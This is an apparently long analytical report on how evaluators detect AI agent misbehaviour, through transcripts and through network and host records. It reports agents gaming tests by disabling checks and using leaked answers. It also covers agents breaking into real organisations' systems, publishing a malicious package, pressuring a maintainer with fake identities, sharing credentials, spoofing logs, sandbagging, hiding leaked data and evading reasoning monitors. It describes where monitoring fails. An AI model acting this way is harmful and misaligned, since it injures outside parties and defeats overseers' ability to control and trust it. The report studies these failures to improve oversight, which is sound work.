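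Kirgis and colleagues then used the transcripts to ask how the agents would cope with real customers. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids, and they used a language model to count how often the agent gave in. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in, which would matter to an airline choosing between them. The factor of four is a rough estimate because it comes from only 13 tasks.

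### Leaked answers and cheating that raised scores

For their leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. One of the scaffolds came from τ-bench's repository. Its prompt included worked examples of how to handle customers, and an automated search of the logs revealed that some of them were actual tasks from the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after they had paid for the runs, and they dropped the scaffold from their analysis. The evidence of the leak was in the agent's instructions, so a check of the final database could not have exposed it, and an evaluator who logs only actions would not have kept those instructions.

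On AssistantBench, where agents answer questions by searching the web, agents found the benchmark's own answers online in eight cases. Conflicting instructions lowered other scores. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer if the information couldn't be found, but the scaffold's were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents explained why they had no answer, and the grader marked the explanation wrong. Reading the logs therefore corrected some scores upwards and others downwards. It also revealed actions that would have been harmful outside a test, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card.

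CAISI searched its old logs for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers implemented it. The definition depends on the evaluator's intentions, not the model's, which makes it easier to apply because a reviewer only has to establish what the agent did and what the task was for.

On Cybench, agents succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of the logs. CAISI found three such cases for GPT-5 and one for o3, and in each the agent had used a published solution to the challenge. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, o3 looked up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of logs. In another 0.2%, a model passed the tests without fixing the fault. For example, o4-mini disabled a failing check instead of correcting the code that made it fail.

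The rate was much higher, at 4.8%, on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where an agent has to exploit a known vulnerability to cause a specified effect on a server. One task required the agent to make the server stop responding, and the grader checked only that the server was down. GPT-4o passed by sending an endless stream of random data, which would overwhelm many servers whether or not they had the vulnerability.

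These percentages are minimums, because the scanner may have missed some successes. False alarms are unlikely, since people confirmed every reported success. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and no guess worked. Such attempts don't distort the score, but they show how an agent behaves when it is stuck.

The UK AI Security Institute's more recent *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counted attempts as well as successes. A language-model monitor read the reasoning and actions in whole runs of hacking tasks and looked for anything outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model tested tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. This figure is not comparable with CAISI's 0.3%, because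 it includes failed attempts and uses a different definition. The institute found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

Transcript evidence can also lead to an experiment that measures how much a behaviour affects scores. According to CAISI's *Background*, Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online and then blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks. Performance fell by about 15%. The transcripts showed what to block, but measuring the effect on scores required a second set of runs.

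### What readers and scanners miss

Nobody closely read most of the material in these studies. Kapoor and colleagues applied their main rubrics to 1,634 transcripts, equivalent to 7.5% of their runs. For failed attempts, the UK AI Security Institute scanned ten transcripts from each model, or 90 in all, at about £30 per statement searched for. At the same price per transcript, searching all 6,390 for a single statement would have cost around £2,100, though shorter transcripts would have cost less. Models and prices have changed since then, but so has the length of the runs.

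Reading a small sample of logs is enough to find a fault like B4's, which affected nearly a third of its attempts, but is likely to miss rare behaviour. If 0.3% of logs contain successful cheating, as on Cybench, someone who reads 100 logs at random has about a 74% chance of finding no examples.

Scanning every transcript solves the sampling problem, but a scanner finds only what its instructions describe. The scanners in the UK AI Security Institute's study checked each message against a fixed list of statements, such as a claim that the task was impossible. They did not check tool calls or reasoning text, so they would have missed a harmful command that the agent didn't comment on. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding an "other" category to catch cases that the definitions don't cover. CAISI's rule of flagging every success that differs from the intended solution goes further, because nobody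 has to predict the shortcut. But the rule works only where an intended solution exists, and it misses harmful actions in failed runs.

Evaluators also do not always know how much their scanners miss. Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of flagged logs by hand, which measures precision but not sensitivity. The UK AI Security Institute only spot-checked its scanners in the earlier study. In the study of cheating, it tested the monitor against examples that people had already found, which is better, but those examples may be the ones that are easy to find. An evaluator can correct a count for a scanner's errors only after measuring how often the scanner makes them.

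Reasoning text doesn't make up for incomplete logs. The UK AI Security Institute found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and it had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of that analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning. Models also did not reliably admit it when the institute asked them afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious.

Even a perfect reader can learn only what the transcript contains. A configuration mistake made one of the institute's hacking tasks impossible to solve. The model working on it wrote and ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt failed and set off a security alert in the institute's own systems. As with the build helper, a transcript can show the code that a model sends to such a service, but it can show what the code does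 there only if some of the output comes back to the model.

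## The view that records must also be kept outside the transcript

Because a transcript may omit the effects of an agent's actions, some researchers and companies also want records made where those effects occur, which includes the network, the machine that hosts the sandbox, and the services the agent contacts. *AgentLoupe* (2026) argues that the same request can lead to different system actions on every run, and that tools which observe only the application cannot capture those actions. This conclusion favours the tracing tool that the paper presents, but two large developers also moved toward monitoring outside the transcript after the incidents of summer 2026. Anthropic now asks outside testers to monitor an agent's network activity as well as its reasoning and actions, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI is adding sensors to the machines that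 host its tests, and both companies continue to use transcripts.

### What each record contains and leaves out

In the version of the build-helper run where a job sends access keys to an outside address, the transcript contains only the command that started the helper. Records kept outside the transcript would contain more, but each has its own gaps.

| Record | What it contains in this run | What it leaves out |
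|---|---|---|
| Network log | Connections to the job server and to an unfamiliar address, with times and sizes | The file read, and the content of encrypted traffic |
| Process and file record on the host | The start of the helper and the job, and the opening of the key file | What happens to the keys on another machine |
| Snapshots before and after the run | The repaired function, and any file the job left behind | Reads, and anything created and deleted between snapshots |
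| Job server's log | The job it handed out, and the address that collected it | Which step of which agent led to the request |

A network log can support some claims that something did not happen. If a complete log of a run contains only 40 kilobytes of outgoing traffic, the agent cannot have sent a 16-megabyte compressed archive over the network, however it encrypted the data. Hugging Face used this kind of evidence after the July intrusion. Agents had read one of its databases, but network logs ruled out bulk extraction, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary on an IT firm's website. The method fails for small secrets such as access keys, which may be only 40 characters long and fit into almost any exchange.

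The log also has to cover every stage of the route. OpenAI's test containers got software packages from an internal server running Artifactory, so that they did not have to contact the public internet. Agents found ways to make this server fetch other material from outside. A list of a container's connections would show only the permitted server, and the outside addresses would appear only in a log of the server's own traffic. The agents also left messages for one another in folder names on the server. In a list of addresses and times, that traffic would be hard to distinguish from ordinary package requests.

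Recorders on the host cover actions that don't use the network. On Linux they often use eBPF, a way to load small programs into the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and other programs go through it to open files, start processes and send data. *AgentSight* (2025) describes another tracer for agents and favours eBPF partly because the kernel checks in advance that each program will finish and use memory safely.

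What such a recorder captures depends on where it runs. A recorder in the host's kernel covers a container's processes, because the container shares that kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a recorder on the host captures little inside it except disk and network traffic. A recorder inside the virtual machine captures more but is easier for the agent to reach. On 9 July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. Ten days later, agents read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent with full control of a machine may be able to stop or alter a recorder on it, so the recorder needs to send its entries promptly to storage that the agent cannot reach.

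Snapshots reveal lasting changes that nobody thought to check for. When OpenAI's responders examined the package server after an outage in early July, they found new plugins, changed settings and an unauthorised administrator account. But an agent can undo or disguise a change before anyone takes a snapshot. In an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after people publicly challenged a code change it had proposed. A snapshot of the page taken after that would contain the edited version.

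The services that an agent contacts may hold the best evidence of its effects, but evaluators don't control those services and may not know which ones to ask for records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model that published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic learned that one of its tests was the source only when it reviewed its transcripts.

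### Linking an event to the step that caused it

If the host's record shows that a process opened the key file at 14:07, a reviewer needs to know whether the agent caused this and, if so, at which step. *AgentSight* calls the distance between what a model intends and what the system does the "semantic gap". Its tracer collects data on both sides by copying the exchange with the model at the encryption library, where the text is still readable, and by recording system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel.

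According to *AgentLoupe*, a separate program then links the two streams using process lineage (which process started which), closeness in time, and matches between the model's response and the arguments of a system call. A second language model analyses the combined trace.

Of these clues, only lineage works in the build-helper run, because the job descends from the helper, which descends from the agent's shell. Timing points to the wrong command, because the model sent the command that started the helper at 14:04 and had sent several others by 14:07. The name of the key file never appears in the model's output, so there is nothing to match.

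Lineage can also fail. When a process's parent exits, Linux gives the process a new parent, so the recorder must have followed the process from the start. If the agent asks a running scheduler to do the work, the new process descends from the scheduler. In Inspect, even an ordinary command doesn't descend from the program that received the model's response, because that program runs outside the container and the container software starts the agent's commands. The harness could supply the link by giving each tool call an identifier, writing it to the log and passing it to the command. The command's child processes would normally inherit the identifier.

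*AgentLoupe* describes a tracer that does more of the linking inside the kernel. Its probes recognise an exchange with a model as it happens and create an identifier for the associated chain of actions. Such a tracer is hard to build because the kernel strictly limits the memory and the number of instructions an eBPF program may use. The design should reduce the guesswork about timing, but a request sent to another machine does not automatically carry the identifier with it.

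A credential often links records on different machines. Many of OpenAI's test workloads shared one credential for the package server, so a log entry that identified the sender only by that credential could have come from any of them. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July. Giving each run its own credential lets a reviewer trace requests to a run, but only if agents don't share their credentials. OpenAI's agents used their message board to share credentials they had found.

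### AISI: a network alert in a test with open internet access

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated computer networks, to compare a new network with an existing one. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

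AISI's security team was the first to notice the behaviour, on the morning of 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began to review the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the proposed code change. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved. By then, up to three days had passed since the first unsanctioned action. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and it acknowledges that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

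The discovery also depended on the agent's use of Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the software project. Because the test allowed internet access, an ordinary connection to GitHub would not have been suspicious in itself, and general monitoring might have missed it. The alert identified a machine and a time, but finding out what the agents had done required automated scans of the transcripts and expert reading across all 122 runs.

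One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Evaluators normally treat runs as separate attempts, but here one run influenced others through a service outside the harness. A reader of a later transcript can see that the agent used an existing account, but may need the earlier transcript or GitHub's own records to find out who created it.

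When AISI disclosed the incident in early August, it said it intended to have METR review it independently and that the two were still discussing the scope. It also said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that might have gone unnoticed. That audit can't rely on old network alerts alone, since an agent that avoided unusual routes might never have triggered one.

### Anthropic: evidence in transcripts that nobody had searched

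Anthropic began to review its own cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that OpenAI's agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in. The review started on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs. In each, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest incident dated from April, so evidence of it had been in Anthropic's transcripts for about three months.

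The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. Anthropic and its testing partner learned of the error only through the review. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that its first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, so the evidence was about seven months old by then. A transcript search covers only the runs that somebody selects. Here the selection depended on which runs Anthropic believed had internet access, and it had already been wrong about that when it configured the tests.

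Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or just under 2%. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

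A network record would have been a much simpler way to find these cases. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, so a single connection to an address outside the test would have revealed the error without anyone having to interpret the agent's behaviour. AISI could not have used this check, because its agents were allowed to go online. Anthropic says that it and its partner could both have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, which suggests that at least some network logs existed.

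Another advantage of network records over monitors that read a model's reasoning is that nothing in the reasoning can alter a list of outside connections. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the incidents, the ones that work during a run caught the behaviour reliably. The ones that read the reasoning after a run caught the other incidents but would have missed the PyPI case, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

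Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The wider access matters because Anthropic's first selection of transcripts left out a relevant case.

Irregular, a company that creates and helps run cybersecurity tests, built the environments in all four incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats this as a weakness in the supply chain for evaluations and refers to its earlier report of "three breaches, three labs, one vendor". According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. A shared vendor can introduce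 the same fault into several companies' tests. One company may also hold the transcripts while another runs the machines, and each may assume the other is checking the network. Anthropic admits that its security work in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, using automated checks after the runs had ended.

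### How the Hugging Face intrusion came to light

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system in which a language model sorts security signals, several of which together exposed the intrusion. By OpenAI's timeline, agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server early on 11 July. The last recorded action came on the afternoon of 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access, so the company reacted in less than two and a half days. It could have reacted faster, since, according to noze, several of Hugging Face's security systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them in time or gave the alerts enough priority.

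When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but could not tell from its records which model it was or whose. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company as saying that it later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, mostly from logs that the agents had left on an outside machine.

OpenAI had received several warnings by then. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether they can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but some of the behaviour had begun earlier, during training. OpenAI gives this sequence:

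- Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to the message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the package server had failed, responders found that someone had taken control of it at administrator level. They rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed on 7 July.
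- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

The responders in June looked at the right records and correctly identified what the agents were doing. But the leaders of incident response did not yet understand what the message board meant, so more logging would not have solved the problem. The July repair closed the route the responders had found, and the agents then found another route.

On 19 July, an alert about unusual requests to OpenAI's identity systems finally started the company's response. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure at the time, and the alert did not concern Hugging Face. Responders began to stop the runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.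 Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account in its investigation. The two companies established the link by comparing records, nine days after the first breach and eight weeks after the warning in May.

The agents' transcripts also contained warning signs. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It had used such monitoring before the incident, but mainly for internal coding agents and less for research tests. OpenAI's claim is plausible, but the company expanded this monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

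The transcripts in this case may also be unreliable. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, but noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Investigators can check a doubtful transcript against records from machines that the agent did not control.

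### Why the incidents need different remedies

The table compares how each incident came to light. The delay runs from the first unauthorised action in the incident to its discovery.

| Incident | Record that exposed it | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | General network monitoring | AISI's security team | Up to 3 days |
| Anthropic, earliest of three incidents, April | Transcripts | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About 3 months |
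| Anthropic, January | Transcripts left out of the first search | Anthropic, while preparing for METR's review | About 7 months |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July | The victim's security signals | Hugging Face | Less than 2.5 days |
| Same intrusion, traced to OpenAI's agents | Matching credentials and account details | OpenAI with Hugging Face | 9 days |

Network and security monitoring exposed incidents within days, while the transcript searches found evidence that was months old. This does not prove that outside records are better, because staff were already watching the security signals and nobody had searched the transcripts for this behaviour before. A live transcript monitor might have been just as fast.

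To close gaps in its records, OpenAI plans a common baseline for monitoring access, networks and cloud controls across its research systems, with further sensors on host machines. These will still not record what an agent does on another organisation's server, so an evaluator has to block the agent's access to that server or get the organisation's logs.

The main problem at AISI was that nobody was watching the evaluation while it ran. A recorder that only stores data doesn't fix this, because a person or program has to be able to intervene. Anthropic has built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

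Anthropic needed to search its unread transcripts, and the fourth incident is a reason to choose transcripts without relying on how the test was supposed to be configured. After its warning in June, OpenAI needed a rule about who must stop a test. Under its new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

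One objection to adding outside records is that they produce more alerts than people can handle, and Hugging Face's uncombined signals partly support it. Stricter containment reduces this problem. If a test environment may connect only to the model's own interface, any other connection deserves attention, and there should be few of them. Anthropic now asks its partners to use this arrangement by default and to verify it before every evaluation. A test that needs the open internet produces thousands of legitimate connections, so a monitor also needs a statement of which targets and actions are in scope. When such tests involve unreleased models, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluators to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes outside that scope.

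## The view that external records cannot settle what an agent intended

Supporters of this view accept that evaluators need external records, but they argue that questions about intention require other evidence, above all the agent's reasoning text. For example, evaluators might learn from a host machine's records that an agent opened a file of access keys at 14:07, and if those records are well linked to the agent's tool calls, they can trace the event to a single call. They still can't tell from the records whether the agent was looking for a setting it needed or for credentials it knew it had no right to use.

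### What a complete log of actions leaves open

Suppose two agents take a physics test and submit the same ten answers, of which six are right. One does its best, while the other knows all ten answers and gets four wrong on purpose because it expects a high score to lead to restrictions. Evaluators call this sandbagging. Each agent makes a single tool call to submit its answers, so even a perfect record of files, processes and network connections would be the same for both.

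Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 expected a penalty for doing too well on physics questions and wrote that it should "intentionally answer incorrectly". On another occasion, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly. Without the reasoning text, the first case would look like ignorance, and there would be no sign in the second that o3 had considered underperforming.

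For an evaluator who wants to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, a claim about what the agent intended is largely a claim about what it would have done in different circumstances, for example if it had been certain that a server belonged to a stranger. The question of what it would have done has an answer whether or not language models have intentions as people do. But a run shows the agent in only one set of circumstances, so even a complete log can leave that question open.

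OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the safety tests of a model released in September, makes a similar distinction. In OpenAI's tests, highly destructive actions were usually incriminating enough to be flagged by a monitor that saw only actions. Such a monitor would struggle to assess a model that did poor AI safety research, because deliberate underperformance and lack of ability can produce the same actions.

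### What three Claude models wrote about their targets

The three models in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July all attacked real systems, but they reasoned about it differently.

Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company when it found a real one with a nearly identical name. It wrote that the website and its users were real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and continued. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded user data and deleted an account.

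Claude Mythos 5, which published the malicious package on PyPI, noticed that the site's bot protection looked like the real internet's. At the next step it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be unacceptable, but then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. According to Anthropic, it did not recognise the genuine authorities that certified its connections, and it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged. When security scanners installed the package, it treated them as scripted actors.

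The third, an internal research model, used about 50,000 tokens on the question and decided that it was in a replica of the internet. It broke into outside systems, later recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

In July, Anthropic largely accepted what the models had written. It said Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In its later assessment, Anthropic withdrew this account and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

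AISI was more cautious about its own incident, which mostly involved the same model, Mythos 5. Although it had reasoning text, AISI said it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent judged that GitHub was "genuinely real". Yet the agent seems to have concluded that the developers it dealt with there were part of the test.

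An agent can therefore accept that a website is real but deny that its users are. Anthropic found the same division when it recreated such tasks in simulation. In 76% of the runs where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted the infrastructure as real but took the people for bots or actors. A reviewer may therefore be unable to give a yes-or-no answer to whether an agent knew its situation was real.

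### Testing a stated belief by changing the evidence

If a belief causes an action, changing the belief should change the action. Anthropic researchers tested this by resampling. They cut a transcript at a chosen step, edited what the model had just seen or written, and let the model continue from there many times.

| Model | Edit to the transcript | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system is real | Actions outside the sandbox stay at about 45% |
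| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host is on the public internet | Uploads by the original route fall to 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record for a business several years old | Actions against the real site barely change, from 69% to 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the site stating that access is not permitted | Actions against the site fall to 23%, nearly all of them reads |
| Opus 4.7 | A message to the model prohibiting access | Actions against the site fall to 0% |
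| Research model | A fictitious name in place of the real company's | Runs in which it stops fall from 5.5% to 0% |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation is real | Runs in which it stops rise to 100% |

Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, signs of a real system raised the share of continuations that called the target possibly real from about 11% to 88%. The model's conduct hardly changed, so its belief that it was in a simulation was probably not what allowed the attack. Even with the explicit line, the model still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of continuations.

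The researchers also showed the run's tool outputs, one at a time and without context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of them likely signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly said so at only about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, but something about the run changed how it read or described it. This is consistent with both a sincere error and a pretence, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

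Opus 4.7 behaved as if having permission mattered more than whether the system was real. It answered yes in 75% of samples when asked whether it was authorised to access the system. But when asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it acknowledged every time that the authorisation did not extend that far.

The research model's results are the hardest to judge from a single transcript. In July, its decision to stop looked like the best conduct of the three models, and Anthropic cautiously noted that it was also the newest. But when Anthropic replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the chances are not independent, it might continue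 indefinitely, and Anthropic doesn't know which is the case. When the instructions offered a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, the model always did so within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone.

Resampling also has weaknesses. The edited transcripts may look artificial, language models graded most of the results, and each continuation begins after the model has already taken many steps, which affect what it does next. A reminder about which systems were in scope made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time when the reminder came last, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Some of the harmful conduct may therefore have come from momentum, a tendency to continue what the model was already doing, which neither "it believed it was in a simulation" nor "it knew and did not care" describes well.

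Anthropic also used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into sentences. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of those the tool's output described the environment as real. Because the tool can invent content, Anthropic treats this as only weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down.

### Reasoning text that is missing or misleading

Outside evaluators may not get the reasoning text. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, could read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing. It could not read the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare how often Astra mentioned being tested with how often the older GPT-5.5 did. The public usually has even less access. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that voluntary incident databases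 usually lack the agent's chain of thought because it may be sensitive. They recommend that developers keep the chain of thought and give it to investigators on request.

A summary is a poor substitute for the model's full written reasoning. "The model concluded that it was in a simulation" would accurately summarise what Mythos 5 wrote about PyPI, but would omit its remark that the upload would be unacceptable if the site were real. A reviewer with only the summary could not have asked why the model dismissed its own objection.

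Full reasoning text may also leave out what drove an action. OpenAI tested this by showing a second model an agent's reasoning, its actions, or both, and asking it questions about what the agent had done. Astra was harder to monitor from its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because it wrote less reasoning and more often wrote none. In one set of health questions, a change the researchers introduced shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that seemed independent of the change. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint.

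Astra was easier to monitor from its actions than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that did not always mean it was less inclined to hide what it was doing. In one task, both models leaked the same confidential figures. GPT-5.6 Sol hid them in acrostics and image data, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments. OpenAI concluded that Astra was no less inclined to hide the leak, but was worse at it.

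OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) warns that models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read their reasoning. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them, so it shows that the model can do this but gives little indication of how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, which suggests that evasion may work mainly on tasks that need little written reasoning. But Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

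Future designs may make reasoning text even less useful. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same network layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written words. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody can read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly sure the design does not explain Astra's greater control over what it writes.

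Training can have a similar effect. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about reward hacking led them to hide their misbehaviour. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which another Anthropic model reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from a grader but left that reasoning out of its written scratchpad.

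Reasoning text can also make a monitor worse. The Anthropic monitor that would have missed the PyPI case flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions with the reasoning included and about 50% without it. The reasoning helped in the research model's case, where the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm. An evaluator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and have a person examine cases where the results differ.

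### When an agent thinks it is in a test

An agent that behaves well only because it thinks it is being tested can produce a clean record that predicts little about its behaviour elsewhere. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. In more recent tests, Apollo found written signs of awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same high setting. The 2025 figures come from a different experiment, so they can't be combined with the later ones to show a trend.

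In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. However, Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model often recognised tests and the testing period was short.

A model can mention a test without acting differently because of it. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had mentioned an evaluation, so the awareness that the models put in writing doesn't explain the improvement. Awareness that Astra didn't write down could still explain it, and a model that writes less may give fewer signs of such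 awareness.

Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's recreated hacking tasks, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they had written that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result may overstate what they would do to real systems. AISI had the same problem with Astra, which attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 simulated challenges and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. If Astra attacks only what it correctly judges to be fake, these attacks are weaker evidence of danger. In the July incidents, however, models wrongly judged real systems to be fake.

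An evaluator who finds signs of awareness can't simply raise the measured rate of misbehaviour, because awareness may have suppressed misconduct in one test and encouraged it in another.

### Hidden and disclosed logging

Hidden logging can show how an agent behaves when nothing it sees mentions logging. Disclosed logging tests how it behaves when told it is being monitored, which is more relevant if a company plans to tell its deployed agents that it monitors them. If an agent behaves well under disclosed logging, supervision may be deterring it, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do unsupervised.

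Two results suggest that what models write depends on who they are told will read it. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the model sometimes shortened that reasoning disproportionately, which occasionally let it escape detection. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 about the harm it might be causing, the model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. Neither result shows whether the models would have acted differently.

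Measuring the effect of disclosing the logging requires an experiment in which the notice is the only difference. An evaluator could randomly assign identical runs to three groups. One group receives no notice, another a notice that the evaluator records files and network connections, and a control group an irrelevant notice of the same length. The same hidden recorder runs in every group, and reviewers judge conduct from its records rather than from the reasoning text, which the notice may alter. The effect of disclosure is *p₀ − p₁*, where *p₀* is the rate of violations with the irrelevant notice and *p₁* is the rate with the logging notice.

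Such an experiment needs more runs when the misbehaviour is rarer. An evaluator needs about 80 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the misbehaviour rate from 40% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level. Having the same chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 2% takes about 1,140 runs per group.

Finding no difference would not prove that recording has no effect, because agents in every group may have assumed that someone was recording them. The evaluator could check by pausing copies of the runs and asking the agents whether they assumed this, though Mythos 5's answers show that the wording of such a question matters a lot. The evaluator could also falsely assure a fourth group that nobody is recording, but if developers did this often, later models might learn to disbelieve such assurances.

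### Decisions that need only the actions

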